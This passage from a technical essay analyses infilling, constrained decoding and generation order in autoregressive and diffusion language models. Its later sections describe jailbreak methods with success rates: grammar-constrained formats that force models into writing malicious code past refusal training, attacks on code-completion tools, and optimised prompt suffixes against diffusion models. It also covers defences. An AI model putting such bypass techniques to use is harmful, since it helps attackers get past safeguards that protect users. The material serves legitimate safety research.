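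The cause is that tokens depend on one another. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that must end in the word "love". If a model chose every token independently, anyone could compute the probability of that ending directly, but such a model would write poor text.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a limit that training can't remove. They consider texts that consist of a logic formula followed by values that make it true. A program can quickly check a finished text. But a model that writes from left to right must compute, before it writes the first value, whether any solution begins with that value, which can be as hard as solving the formula.

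Lin and colleagues show that no autoregressive model can assign positive probability to exactly these texts if its size and the time it takes to predict a token grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means roughly that programs of moderate size can't solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. More data or longer training doesn't remove this limit. A model can avoid it by writing hidden text first, such as an analysis of the problem, but they show that hidden text at the end adds no power. A model that reasons before it answers might therefore be able to plan for a later passage that it would otherwise miss.

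Both results concern the hardest cases. They rule out an exact method that is efficient for every gap, but most gaps in ordinary writing are probably much easier to fill than a logic formula with 100 variables is to solve.

### Putting the later text first

Developers usually avoid the calculation by training a model to fill gaps directly. The standard method, fill-in-the-middle training, comes from Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, who built on similar earlier work. Their software cuts a training document into three parts at random and moves the middle part to the end, with special tokens to mark the boundaries. For the function above, the model reads the parts in this order:

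| Order | Part | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the gap | `def average(numbers):` and `total = sum(numbers)` |
| 2 | After the gap | `return total / count` |
| 3 | Middle | `count = len(numbers)` |

The model still writes the middle from left to right, but by then it has read that the function will divide by `count`. If the middle consists of the tokens m₁, …, mₖ, its probability is

Q(m | p, s) = Q(m₁ | p, s) × Q(m₂ | p, s, m₁) × … × Q(mₖ | p, s, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁)

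where Q stands for the predictions of the newly trained model. This is the chain rule again, with s added to every factor, and it requires no sum over middles. When the model judges that the middle connects to the later text, it writes an end token, and the software moves the middle back into place.

Bavarian and colleagues trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with half of the documents rearranged, and found no loss in ordinary left-to-right writing. They tested the largest model by removing parts of working Python functions and running the completed code. It filled 73.0% of one-line gaps correctly and 40.6% of gaps that could span several lines. Rearranging 90% of the documents raised these figures to 75.1% and 44.1%. Teaching a finished model to fill gaps took much more additional computation than including this training from the start.

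Q has only learned to approximate the answer that Bayes' rule gives for the original model. Pachet and Roy point out that infilling systems of this kind replace the original model instead of sampling from it exactly. Q is also autoregressive, so the limit that Lin and colleagues proved applies to it too.

The approximation fails most visibly when the text before the gap has little to do with the text after it. Bavarian and colleagues found that the model then tends to write a very long middle and usually reaches the length limit before connecting the two. Even with easy gaps, it may not stop in time, may ignore the later text and write its own ending, or may copy the later text repeatedly. They recommend generating several middles and preferring those in which the model wrote the end token. If an attacker fixes an unlikely phrase after a gap, the phrase will certainly appear in the finished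 text, but the model may not write a middle that leads up to it convincingly.

Models without this training usually fill gaps poorly, though *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) got better results from them by placing the later text first than by leaving it out. In *Meet in the Middle* (2023), one model writes forwards from the left side of the gap and another writes backwards from the right until the two texts meet. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2026), Xue, Xie and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary autoregressive design to predict tokens in any order, although it learned more slowly at first. Diffusion models can fill gaps without rearranging the text, but writing in fixed left-to-right blocks restricts this ability, as Arriola and Kuleshov note in *Set Diffusion* (2026).

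### Ruling out tokens at each step

Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged and limits the tokens that the software may draw. The limits come from a template or a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines valid text, for instance in a data format or a programming language. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

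P′(v | x, y) = P(v | x, y) / Σ P(w | x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response so far, v is an allowed token, and the sum runs over all allowed tokens w. If the rules allow only one token, that token gets probability 1, however low a probability the model gave it. A template can therefore force whole phrases in the middle of a response and let the model fill in the fields between them.

The software checks that some valid continuation exists, but not how probable it is under the model. Suppose a template for the function leaves the third line free and fixes the fourth as `return total / count`. The model chooses the free line from the text before it, using the probabilities in the second column of the first table. In 70% of runs, the free line returns the result immediately, so the program never reaches the fixed line that the software adds next. The free line defines `count` in 10%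 of runs, whereas the correct share would be 96%. Every result is valid Python with the required last line, but the unconstrained model gave the most common combination of lines a probability of only 0.0007.

Retraining can't always solve this either. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves, assuming P ≠ NP, that for some models and rules, no efficient autoregressive model can produce all and only the texts that the original model could write and the rule allows.

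### The cost of correcting the choice

The simplest correction is rejection sampling. The model writes freely, and the software discards every attempt that doesn't contain the fixed passage in the right place. The accepted middles have exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule. In the example, the products in the table add up to 0.0627, which is the probability that an attempt is accepted, so it takes about 16 attempts on average to get one. If the fixed passage had ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, it would take an average of ten billion attempts.

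A method that needs less computation draws several middles, has the model calculate the probability of the fixed passage after each one, and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. It doesn't have to wait for the passage to appear by chance, but it can choose only among the middles it has drawn. With ten draws, there is a 35% chance that none of them defines `count`. With 50, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but this takes five times the computation. In a longer gap, suitable middles may be so rare that thousands of draws would miss them all.

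Sequential Monte Carlo methods make this kind of selection repeatedly while the model writes. They keep a set of partial drafts, copy the promising ones and drop the rest. This saves computation when the early part of a draft shows whether the fixed passage will fit. Otherwise, the method may drop drafts that would have led to that passage. Pachet and Roy warn that users of approximate methods generally don't know which valid middles the method can reach, or whether it produces them in the right proportions.

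### What each interface gives an attacker

In an infilling interface, the attacker's text on both sides of the gap can influence the middle, but the model chooses every word that fills the gap. A template lets the attacker dictate exact words partway through the response. Unless the prompt also mentions those words, the model has no information about them until the software inserts them, so they can influence only the text that follows, much as a forced opening does.

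In the toy model with three openings, a template that forces the attacker's phrase after the opening does not change how often the model produces each opening. One response in five therefore has the phrase after opening C, where the model would never have written it unforced. An ideal infilling model would avoid C, because it generates the opening with the phrase already in its input.

A template also fixes a phrase's place in the structure of the response more easily than its token position. A phrase that follows a free field may start at token 30 in one response and token 90 in the next, unless the template fixes the field's length.

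### Does refusal training carry over?

Refusal training mostly teaches models to decline in ordinary sentences, which a strict format may not allow. Suppose a trained model refuses a harmful request in prose with probability 0.98, writes harmful code with probability 0.015 and writes harmless code with probability 0.005. If the format permits only code and the first token settles which kind of response follows, rescaling the two code probabilities to sum to 1 raises the probability of harmful code to 0.015 / 0.02, or 0.75. The training made the model less likely to write code but did little to make the code it writes safe.

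In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) tested an attacker who can write the prompt and force the output into an ordinary code format. They used ten models, 502 malicious coding requests from two benchmarks, and a language model as the judge. Imposing the format raised the average attack success rate from 54.9% to 81.8% on the five models they ran themselves, and from 22.0% to 67.4% on the five they reached through an API.

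A second measure counted only code that did what the request specified. By that measure, the format still raised the averages from 36.6% to 54.6% and from 11.0% to 36.6%, with the larger increase on the API models. These figures are lower than the judge's because much of the code it called harmful would not have met the request.

The researchers then trained models to prefer a refusal in prose to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. For the harmless examples, they used varied programs unrelated to the request, because a format could easily exclude a single stock reply. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average success rates across the two benchmarks were as follows.

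| Version of the model | No format imposed | Code format imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| With more refusal training | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| Trained on refusals and harmless code | 2.1% | 5.6% |

More refusal training made the model much safer in ordinary use but hardly safer under the format. Training on harmless code closed most of that gap, and Zhang, Lu and Li report only a minor loss of ability on ordinary programming tasks. They tested only requests for code. Many structured outputs contain a free-text field where a model could still refuse, so the gap may be smaller for those formats.

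The evidence on infilling is harder to interpret. *From Completion to Editing* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a benchmark of attacks against code completion tools. The attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time against two base models that used fill-in-the-middle, and 5.5% to 20% of the time against chat models from the same two families. The chat models used an editing format in which the model first repeats the code to be changed and then writes a replacement.

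The comparison changes both the model and the format, and the base models had no refusal training to carry over. To find out whether infilling itself weakens refusals, researchers would have to test one safety-trained model in both formats. That is difficult because chat models expect a conversation as input, which conflicts with the special tokens used for fill-in-the-middle. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked chat models in plain words to fill gaps, the models scored up to 59% lower than the base models on standard completion tests. Developers of completion tools therefore have a practical reason to use base models, which leaves those tools without refusal training unless the developers add their own safeguards.

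## Do diffusion language models really write in any order?

The diffusion language models that researchers have measured write mostly from left to right, although the design of a masked diffusion model allows it to commit token 200 before token 1. Such a model could write the later text itself, whereas infilling requires someone to supply it. If models often wrote later text first, an attacker might influence the middle of a response before the model had settled on an opening, and refusal training that acts mainly on the first few tokens could take effect too late.

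### Measuring the order

*DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two scores for how closely a model follows left-to-right order, global and local AR-ness ("AR" stands for autoregressive). Global AR-ness@k is the share of steps in which the decoder fills one of the k leftmost blanks. Local AR-ness@k is the share of steps in which the k positions just before the new token are the ones the decoder filled in the previous k steps.

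Zhong and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a standard statistic that compares two rankings. It considers every pair of tokens in a text. A pair is concordant if the decoder commits the earlier position first, and discordant if it commits the later position first. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n tokens,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

A strict left-to-right order gives 1 and a strict right-to-left order gives −1. Suppose a model writes "Trains leave at nine." in five steps, one token at a time.

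| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Trains | leave | at | nine | . |
| Step at which the decoder commits it | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The decoder committed the full stop before "leave", "at" and "nine", but it comes after them in the sentence, so three of the ten pairs are discordant and seven are concordant. This gives τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Global AR-ness@1 is 0.8, because the decoder filled the leftmost blank in four steps out of five. Local AR-ness@1 is 0.4, because only two of the five tokens, "at" and "nine", are immediately to the right of the token committed just before them.

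Two tokens that the decoder commits in the same step count as neither a concordant nor a discordant pair, so parallel filling lowers τ even when the order is strictly left to right. A block of 32 tokens filled from left to right in four groups of eight has a τ of 0.77, and a block filled in a single step has a τ of 0.

### The order in a 100-billion-parameter model

In January 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared eight masked diffusion models with autoregressive models on 58 benchmarks. They also studied the order in which the largest diffusion model, LLaDA2-flash, fills in text. It has 100 billion parameters and writes in blocks. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code, but lower on language understanding and on agent tasks, in which a model calls other software.

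If there are no ties, a τ of 0.8 means that one pair in ten is out of order, or about 50 of the 496 pairs in a block of 32. The order is therefore close to left to right but not strict. The lower values on agent tasks may partly reflect ties, since the model also filled more tokens per step on those tasks. Ties may also partly explain why τ was close to zero in responses where the model got stuck repeating itself, since it filled five to seven times as many tokens per step as usual in those responses.

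The clearest exception comes at the end of a response, where τ dropped in the final block in every subject area. Zhong and colleagues explain that the model tends to place the end marker first and then fill in the text before it. They also found brief drops at transitions, such as the point where reasoning ends and the answer begins. Based on selected examples, they suggest that the model places structural markers early to plan what follows.

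They also report that the model fills in names, numbers and punctuation early, and adjectives late. However, they define the "step" in this analysis as a token's position within its block, so the figures may show where such words usually appear rather than when the model fills them in.

Departing from reading order is more useful in Sudoku, because an easy square can be anywhere in the grid. Zhong and colleagues state that diffusion models learn to fill the easiest blanks first, but the detailed results they give are for accuracy, not fill order. After ten passes through 50 training puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter diffusion model Dream solved 80 of 100 new ones. The autoregressive Qwen3-8B solved 55 after fifty passes. Both had to output the finished grid without any reasoning, which is particularly hard for an autoregressive model because it must fill the top row before it has worked out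 the rest.

These measurements describe the order within a block. Over a whole response, most of the order comes from writing the blocks in sequence. In a response of ten blocks of 32 tokens, τ would be about 0.9 even if the order within every block were random. Token 200 is in the seventh block, so the model commits the first 192 tokens before it can fill it. An attacker who wants to influence token 200 before the opening is written would need a model that doesn't write in blocks, or control of the decoding software.

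### Why the order runs from left to right

Most decoders commit the model's most confident predictions first, and confidence is usually highest next to text that is already known. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) measured this on LLaDA with 400 questions and a maximum length of 128 tokens. The average probability of the most likely token fell steeply over the first 15 positions, then rose again near the end, where the model predicted end markers. A confidence-based decoder therefore tends to start next to the prompt and work to the right, but it may also place an end marker early.

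The model's confidence in its prediction for a blank falls with distance from the text already filled in, because the text in between is still undecided. This also makes it hard to dictate a later phrase through a prompt. The most likely token for a distant blank is often a comma or "the", which fits almost anywhere.

A model's training history also affects the order in which it writes. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured global AR-ness@1 for LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, and Dream, which started as an autoregressive model.

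| Model | Filling by confidence | After further training on long reasoning | With Fast-dLLM, a method for faster decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Dream-7B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

For comparison, a random order within a block of 32 would score about 0.13 on average. Li and colleagues decoded LLaDA in blocks, so its score partly reflects the imposed block order. Even so, Dream stayed closer to left-to-right order. Converting an autoregressive model takes relatively little training, which may leave its left-to-right tendency in place. Fast-dLLM v2, for instance, converted a model trained on 18 trillion tokens by training it on about one billion more.

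Li and colleagues argue that a main cause is the training data. They divided texts into segments and measured how much better an autoregressive model predicted each one when given the earlier segments as well as the prompt. The improvement was large for ordinary web text and mathematical reasoning, and in the reasoning data it grew as the solutions went on. This shows that the segments depend on each other, but they did not test whether later segments help to predict earlier ones equally well. The increase after training on long reasoning is more direct evidence, though it was substantial only for LLaDA.

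Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, add a cause that is specific to block diffusion. When a block model learns to fill a block, it sees all earlier blocks in full and no later ones. A model that learns from whole sequences sees visible and hidden tokens scattered on both sides. Left-to-right decoding requires predictions from a complete left side and an empty right side. If k tokens precede a position within a block of L tokens, the probability that training shows exactly this pattern is

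1 / ((L + 1) × C(L, k))

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. For a block of 32, this is about 0.03 at the first position and 5 × 10⁻¹¹ near the middle. In the middle of a 1,024-token sequence trained as a whole, it is about 10⁻³¹⁰.

The exact pattern almost never occurs in the middle of a block either, so Hou and Kwok also calculate how closely the average training example resembles it. The match is 50% in the first block, 75% in the second and 95% in the tenth. The whole increase comes from the completed earlier blocks, and the match within the current block stays at 50%. The calculation therefore explains why block models are accustomed to a finished left side better than it explains the order in which they write within a block.

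Hou and Kwok compared strict left-to-right decoding with three rules that choose which positions to fill based on the model's certainty. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Training | Best of the three certainty rules | Strict left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | From scratch, whole sequences | 45.7% | 41.5% |
| Dream 7B | Converted, whole sequences | 51.8% | 52.4% |
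| SDAR 8B | Converted, blocks | 77.4% | 79.3% |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these differences amount to seven, one and three problems. The result for block models is firmer, because strict left-to-right order also gave the best average over six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 3.0 points, for all three block models that Hou and Kwok tested. The result for LLaDA is less certain, because in Li and colleagues' comparison it scored 71.9% when decoding from left to right and 51.9% when decoding by confidence.

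SDAR also followed left-to-right order more closely than Dream, although both began as autoregressive models. This suggests that training on blocks adds to the effect of conversion, but the two models also differ in their starting points and training data.

### The cost of filling several positions at once

Diffusion models are faster than autoregressive ones mainly because they can commit several tokens per step. To do so, the decoder treats the tokens as independent of each other, given the text already in place. For two blanks y₁ and y₂ and known text x, it uses

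P(y₁, y₂ | x) ≈ P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x)

Suppose the sentence in the library example from the first section is equally likely to end "on weekdays" or "every day". The model then correctly gives "on" and "every" a probability of 0.5 each in one position, and "weekdays" and "day" 0.5 each in the next. If the decoder draws both words in the same step, half of the results will be "on day" or "every weekdays".

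Zhong and colleagues express this loss with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a group of tokens Y filled in one step, the divergence from the true distribution is at least

Σ H(yᵢ | x) − H(Y | x)

Here each word has one bit of uncertainty on its own, and the pair also has only one bit because either word determines the other. The minimum loss is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. More training can't remove it, since the individual predictions are already correct. The loss disappears if the decoder fills one position and runs the model again before filling the other.

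Always choosing the most likely token doesn't avoid the problem. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* gives an example with 100 short texts, of which 34 begin with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. A is the most common first token and B the most common second token, so a decoder that fills both at once produces AB, although A′B is the most common pair. Left-to-right decoding also produces AB, because it chooses A first. Starting with B, the more confident prediction, leads to A′B.

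Some tokens depend so little on each other that filling them in together does almost no harm. Zhong and colleagues found that the groups of tokens LLaDA2-flash most often filled in one step were line breaks, punctuation, formatting and stock phrases. The model also filled in more tokens per step when its answers were correct than when they were incorrect, probably because it is more confident on questions it can answer.

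Hou and Kwok directly measured how much accuracy SDAR loses when it fills several tokens at once. They made it commit a fixed number of tokens per step, always from the left. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, it solved 78.0% of problems with one token per step, 57.7% with two and 23.5% with four. The order was the same throughout, so the loss comes from filling tokens together.

A smaller block limits how many tokens the decoder can commit at once. Several of the more accurate models in Zhong and colleagues' comparison used blocks of only four tokens. The researchers also ran LLaDA2-flash with three block sizes.

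| Benchmark | Blocks of 32 | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.1% | 62.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 89.1% | 86.6% | 42.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 42.1% |
| College mathematics | 88.6% | 88.9% | 88.5% |

Dependence between tokens probably explains only part of the loss. The smaller LLaDA2-mini lost much less with blocks of 128. Its score fell from 94.2% to 89.1% on GSM8K and hardly changed on college mathematics. Blocks of 128 may also have been unlike those used in training.

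Zhong and colleagues conclude that masked diffusion models still trail autoregressive models of similar size, mainly because they fill in tokens in parallel. But *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports a diffusion model that beats Seed-Coder, an autoregressive coding model of the same size, on almost every coding benchmark while reusing its data and training process.

### Attempts to change the order

When Li and colleagues had the decoder choose positions at random, global AR-ness fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on mathematics collapsed.

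They then changed the training data. For each problem, they had another model write several independent solutions, which they placed side by side, followed by a summary with the correct answer. During generation, the decoder had to fill some blanks in every solution at each step, so it couldn't finish one before starting the next. With four tokens per step, Dream solved 60.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 46.5% after training on the same solutions placed one after another.

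Most of this gain came from the training data. The newly trained Dream still solved 57.4% with the ordinary confidence rule. Without the new training, Dream solved 31.0% with the new decoder, less than the 35.0% it solved with the ordinary rule. The intervention does change the order, since the model writes the start of its third solution long before the end of its first. But the software partly imposes this order by fixing the headings that separate the solutions and forcing the model to work on all of them.

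Gong and colleagues found that a higher temperature varies the order in which their 7-billion-parameter coding model writes words, as well as which words it chooses. They also developed a form of reinforcement learning that made the model rely less on left-to-right order and raised its coding scores by 4.4%. Whoever controls the decoding settings or the training can therefore shift the writing order to some extent.

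By contrast, Hou and Kwok's method, PARD, starts at the leftmost blank and commits tokens up to the first one that falls below a confidence threshold. On three block models, it scored 2.4 to 4.4 points higher on average than the usual parallel rule, which commits every token above the threshold regardless of position. It was also 1.3 to 3.6 times as fast as filling one token at a time.

One of their examples shows how a later token can determine earlier text. SDAR was asked to write a function that counts letters, which had to include a check for empty input. For the position right after the function's first line, the model gave a probability of 0.20 to "if", which would have begun the check. For the next position, it gave 0.28 to "=". The usual rule committed "=" first, which turned the line into an assignment and left no room for the check, so the program failed on empty input. PARD filled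 the earlier position first, with "if", and produced a working program.

The "=" could shape the text before it only because the decoder had committed it. The decoder discards predictions it doesn't commit, so a model may predict the same word for the middle of a response at every step without ever receiving that word as input. In *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models*, Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026) trained existing models to receive their previous predictions as an additional input, which improved the quality of the text. This could also let a tentative guess about a later passage influence earlier words. In LLaDA2.1, even committed tokens can change, because the model can replace one when it becomes confident enough in a different token.

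### Diffusion models in commercial use

The best-documented commercial diffusion models in late 2026 are the Mercury models from Inception, a California company. Inception released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026 and sells access through its own API and other platforms. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, the model produces 1,068 tokens per second, and early customers use it for customer support, tutoring, data engineering and web navigation. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that dozens of companies had already put the earlier Mercury 2 into production.

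Much less is known about how Mercury 3 decodes. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) describes a process that starts with rough, noisy output and refines many tokens in parallel. Cardei and colleagues count Mercury among masked diffusion systems but do not distinguish between its versions. Inception's announcement does not give a block size or filling order, or explain whether later steps can change tokens already placed.

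Developers of open models disclose more, including block sizes, and anyone who runs these models can record the order in which they write tokens. Mercury's customers receive only the finished text or a stream of it, so we can't tell from measurements on LLaDA, Dream and SDAR how Mercury fills the middle of a response.

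## Can a prompt alone reach the middle of a diffusion model's response?

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that it mostly can't, because diffusion models write nearly from left to right. They assume an attacker with prompt-only access and unlimited attempts. Their argument, which they also presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, runs as follows:

- A diffusion model fills its response nearly from left to right, whatever the prompt.
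- A prompt aimed at a later position works against this order and rarely succeeds.
- A prompt-only attacker can therefore influence the start of a response but not the middle.
- A developer can train the model's predictions at any position, so the middle is a good place for a defence.

The last point is the basis for their own defence, MOSA, which trains a model to write refusals in the middle of its responses.

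### Three experiments on LLaDA

Xie and colleagues measured the order in which LLaDA-8B-Instruct filled in tokens on 50 prompts, some harmless and some harmful. The model wrote 128 tokens in 32 steps, an average of four per step. The average position of the newly filled tokens rose almost in a straight line with each step, and the line was nearly the same for harmless and harmful prompts. Filling four tokens at a time strictly from the left would give an average position of 2.5 in the first step and 126.5 in the last. A random order would give about 64.5 throughout.

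An average can hide departures from this order. A step that fills positions 1, 2, 3 and 90 has the same average as one that fills 22, 23, 25 and 26. Block order alone can also produce a rising line. With four blocks of 32, each filled at random, the average would rise in four stages from about 16.5 to 112.5. Xie and colleagues don't report a block size. But independent measurements show the same general tendency, so the first point of the argument is well supported for the open models that researchers have studied.

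In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues adapted the suffix search of Zou and colleagues to LLaDA. For 100 harmful requests, they searched for suffixes that would make the model produce either a phrase of agreement at the first token or a phrase introducing a further step at the thirtieth. The attack succeeded in 33% of cases at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth, a difference far too large to be chance.

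In the third experiment, they asked the model in plain words to begin a given phrase at a given place. They report that it couldn't, but they don't say how many times they tried. In their one example, the phrase is a refusal that should start at the fifth word. Refusal training is unlikely to have caused the failure, because the model was asked to write a refusal. The order in which the model fills in tokens is also an unlikely cause, because a model that fills four tokens per step from the left would reach the fifth word in about the second step. The model may be bad at counting words, as autoregressive models often are.

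### Does the order explain the failures?

Xie and colleagues call the suffix search an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, because it uses the model's own weights to find which prompt changes would help. But Zou and colleagues designed the search for autoregressive models. The version adapted for diffusion models scores each suffix by the model's first prediction, made while the whole response is still blank, and this score can make a later phrase look much harder to produce than it is.

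Suppose a suffix makes the model certain to write a phrase of four different tokens, but the phrase is equally likely to start at any of ten positions, including position 30. The phrase then has a probability of 0.1 of starting at position 30, and in the first prediction each token also has a probability of 0.1 at its intended position. The score multiplies the four token probabilities as if they were independent, which gives the phrase a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, a thousand times too low. The problem is smaller at the start of a response, where a phrase of agreement has an obvious position.

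A good score wouldn't guarantee success either, because the decoder keeps only a few of its first predictions. In a model that fills in its response from the left, the prediction for position 30 is rarely one of them.

The two targets differed in wording as well as position. Answers often begin with agreement, but a phrase introducing a further step is only one of many things that could appear at the thirtieth token. Xie and colleagues tried only one later position, and they don't report how often either phrase appears without a suffix. They also don't say whether success in this test meant that the phrase appeared or that a judge found the response harmful.

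Even with matched phrases, a later target might be harder to reach for reasons unrelated to diffusion. In an autoregressive model, the attacker has to influence a later phrase through every text that could come before it. Xie and colleagues didn't run their test on an autoregressive model, so they can't separate this difficulty from the effect of generation order.

In an appendix, they argue that the middle of an autoregressive model's response isn't a separate target for defenders, because each token there extends the text before it. But if LLaDA writes nearly from left to right, most of its middle extends earlier text too. The first point of their argument therefore weakens the contrast between diffusion and autoregressive models that the rest of the argument depends on.

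### Harmful content without a chosen phrase

The 2% result is for placing a chosen phrase at a chosen position, which an attacker looking for harmful instructions doesn't need to do. Xie and colleagues also ran eight existing prompt attacks on LLaDA without their defence. On requests from AdvBench, these succeeded 65% to 80% of the time by their own judge's scoring and 57% to 77% by a second judge's. A detailed harmful answer normally has harmful content in its middle as well as at its start, so the prompts gave attackers considerable control over the meaning of the middle, even if they couldn't control it exactly.

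Their own judge is hard to assess because its reported figures can't all be right. They report that it agreed with human labels 92% of the time, but also that it wrongly flagged 12% of harmless responses and missed 14% of harmful ones, which implies an accuracy between 86% and 88%. The second judge's rates are high enough to support the same conclusion.

### Changing only the order

A direct test of the argument would change only the decoding order and keep the model, requests, phrases and search effort the same. It could compare strict left-to-right order, confidence-based order, random order, and an order that fills the target position first. The software should commit one token per step and treat the response as a single block, so that neither parallel filling nor block order affects the result. Researchers would need to repeat the suffix search for each order, because a suffix that works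 with one may not work with another.

They could then count how often the phrase appears at the chosen position, how often it appears anywhere, and how often a paraphrase appears instead. Each count would need a baseline without a suffix. If left-to-right order protects the middle, the phrase should appear at position 30 more often when the decoder fills that position first.

The toy model with three openings gives a reason to doubt that deciding the phrase first would help the attacker. With an ideal model and random draws, the attacker's phrase appears with probability 0.33 whether the model chooses the opening or the phrase first. If the software always takes the most likely option (temperature zero), deciding the phrase first hurts the attacker. Working from the left, the model chooses opening A and then the phrase, which has a probability of 0.6 after A. If it decides the later position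 first, it chooses a single alternative with probability 0.67 over the phrase, which has 0.33. Researchers should therefore run the comparison with random draws as well as at temperature zero.

The closest existing experiment is in *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four diffusion models with six decoding orders, including strict left to right, right to left and random. Averaged over the models, plain harmful requests produced a harmful response at most 2% of the time under every order, so changing the order alone was not enough to undo the models' refusals. But Mo and colleagues did not try to place phrases or optimise prompts for each order. They also divided each 256-token response into blocks of 64 tokens, which may have limited how far the orders differed over the whole response.

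### Do later steps correct an unsafe response?

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) suggests that repeated denoising gradually removes the effect of an attack, which would be another reason prompt attacks often fail on diffusion models.

The first test of the suffix search used LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further preference training, and forced it to decode strictly from left to right. The attack succeeded on 16% of requests from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. In the main tests, plain requests succeeded 10% of the time, so the suffixes seem to have added little. Decoding from left to right is evidently not enough to make a response easy to steer from the prompt.

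He et al. compare the 16% with a rate of about 50% that another study reported for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. The two models had different training, and the rates come from separate studies, so we can't attribute the gap to diffusion alone.

When they examined individual runs, they saw fragments of agreement in early steps that often gave way to a refusal. To explain this, they define a distance from safety, which is the probability that the text at a given step is not safe. Writing dₖ for this distance with k steps remaining, they assume that

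dₖ₋₁ ≤ αₖ × dₖ, with 0 ≤ αₖ < 1

If an attack leaves the distance at no more than δ with k steps remaining, the final distance is at most δ × αₖ × … × α₁. With 32 steps remaining and every α equal to 0.9, the final distance is at most 3.4% of δ. If every α is 0.99, the limit is 72% of δ, which is little protection. More steps don't necessarily bring this limit close to zero, because the factors can approach 1 so quickly that their product stays well above zero. For example, the product of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on never falls below 1/2.

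The reduction at each step is an assumption, not derived from how these models work. To support it, He and colleagues sampled responses at each step and counted as safe those containing an expression from a fixed list, such as an apology. Across 100 requests with optimised suffixes, the share of samples without such an expression fell as denoising went on.

The share could fall even if the model was going to refuse from the start. Early predictions fill many blanks at once and can be garbled, so a complete apology may become readable only later. The curve also can't represent a falling risk of a harmful final response. If 30% of runs under an attack end in a harmful response, the chance of that outcome, averaged across runs, must be 30% after every step, so runs that become safer along the way are balanced by others that become less safe.

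In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of the refusal before the model had committed any token. From the model's first prediction for an entirely blank response, they calculated the ratio of the probability of 36 words typical of refusals to that of 32 words typical of compliance. This ratio was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% of the time for two LLaDA models and 90% for Dream. When the model went on to refuse, the ratio favoured refusal throughout, so later steps may have nothing to correct in ordinary refusals. Bach and colleagues did not test optimised suffixes, which might change this first prediction.

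### What can change after a token is committed?

In standard decoding, committed tokens stay fixed, and *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) points out that early errors persist. This is hard to reconcile with the description by He and colleagues of the early fragments as "corrected". If the decoder commits "Sure" at position 1, the word remains in the response. The model can still refuse afterwards, but so can an autoregressive model.

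A fragment that disappears must therefore have been a prediction that the decoder never committed. This agrees with He and colleagues' description of decoding, in which each step updates only blank positions. Later steps may still make a response safer, but only by choosing new text. *DiffuGuard* (2025) reports that tokens from the early steps play a decisive role in whether the final response is safe, which makes later steps less able to undo an attack.

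Even decoders that can reopen committed tokens may rarely change them. In one configuration tested in *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026), the decoder chose a different token for only 1.2% of the positions it reopened on school mathematics problems. The rate could be higher for harmful text, where a refusal would compete with the original answer.

He and colleagues also found that prompts which place a harmful request inside a larger, harmless-looking context still often succeeded.

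### A stronger search

Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, showed how much the success of an optimised prompt depends on the search used to find it. Their attacker can control only the prompt, but needs the model's weights to find the suffix. They tested 20-token suffixes, the same length Zou and colleagues used, on the requests in JailbreakBench.

A diffusion model can reach the same response by filling its positions in many different orders, so the exact probability of a target response is impractical to calculate. One version of the search estimated this probability from random samples of partly filled responses. The other used only the model's first prediction, when the response was still blank. The table shows the attack success rates.

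| Model | Plain request | Search using random samples | Search using the first prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 2.0% | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% |
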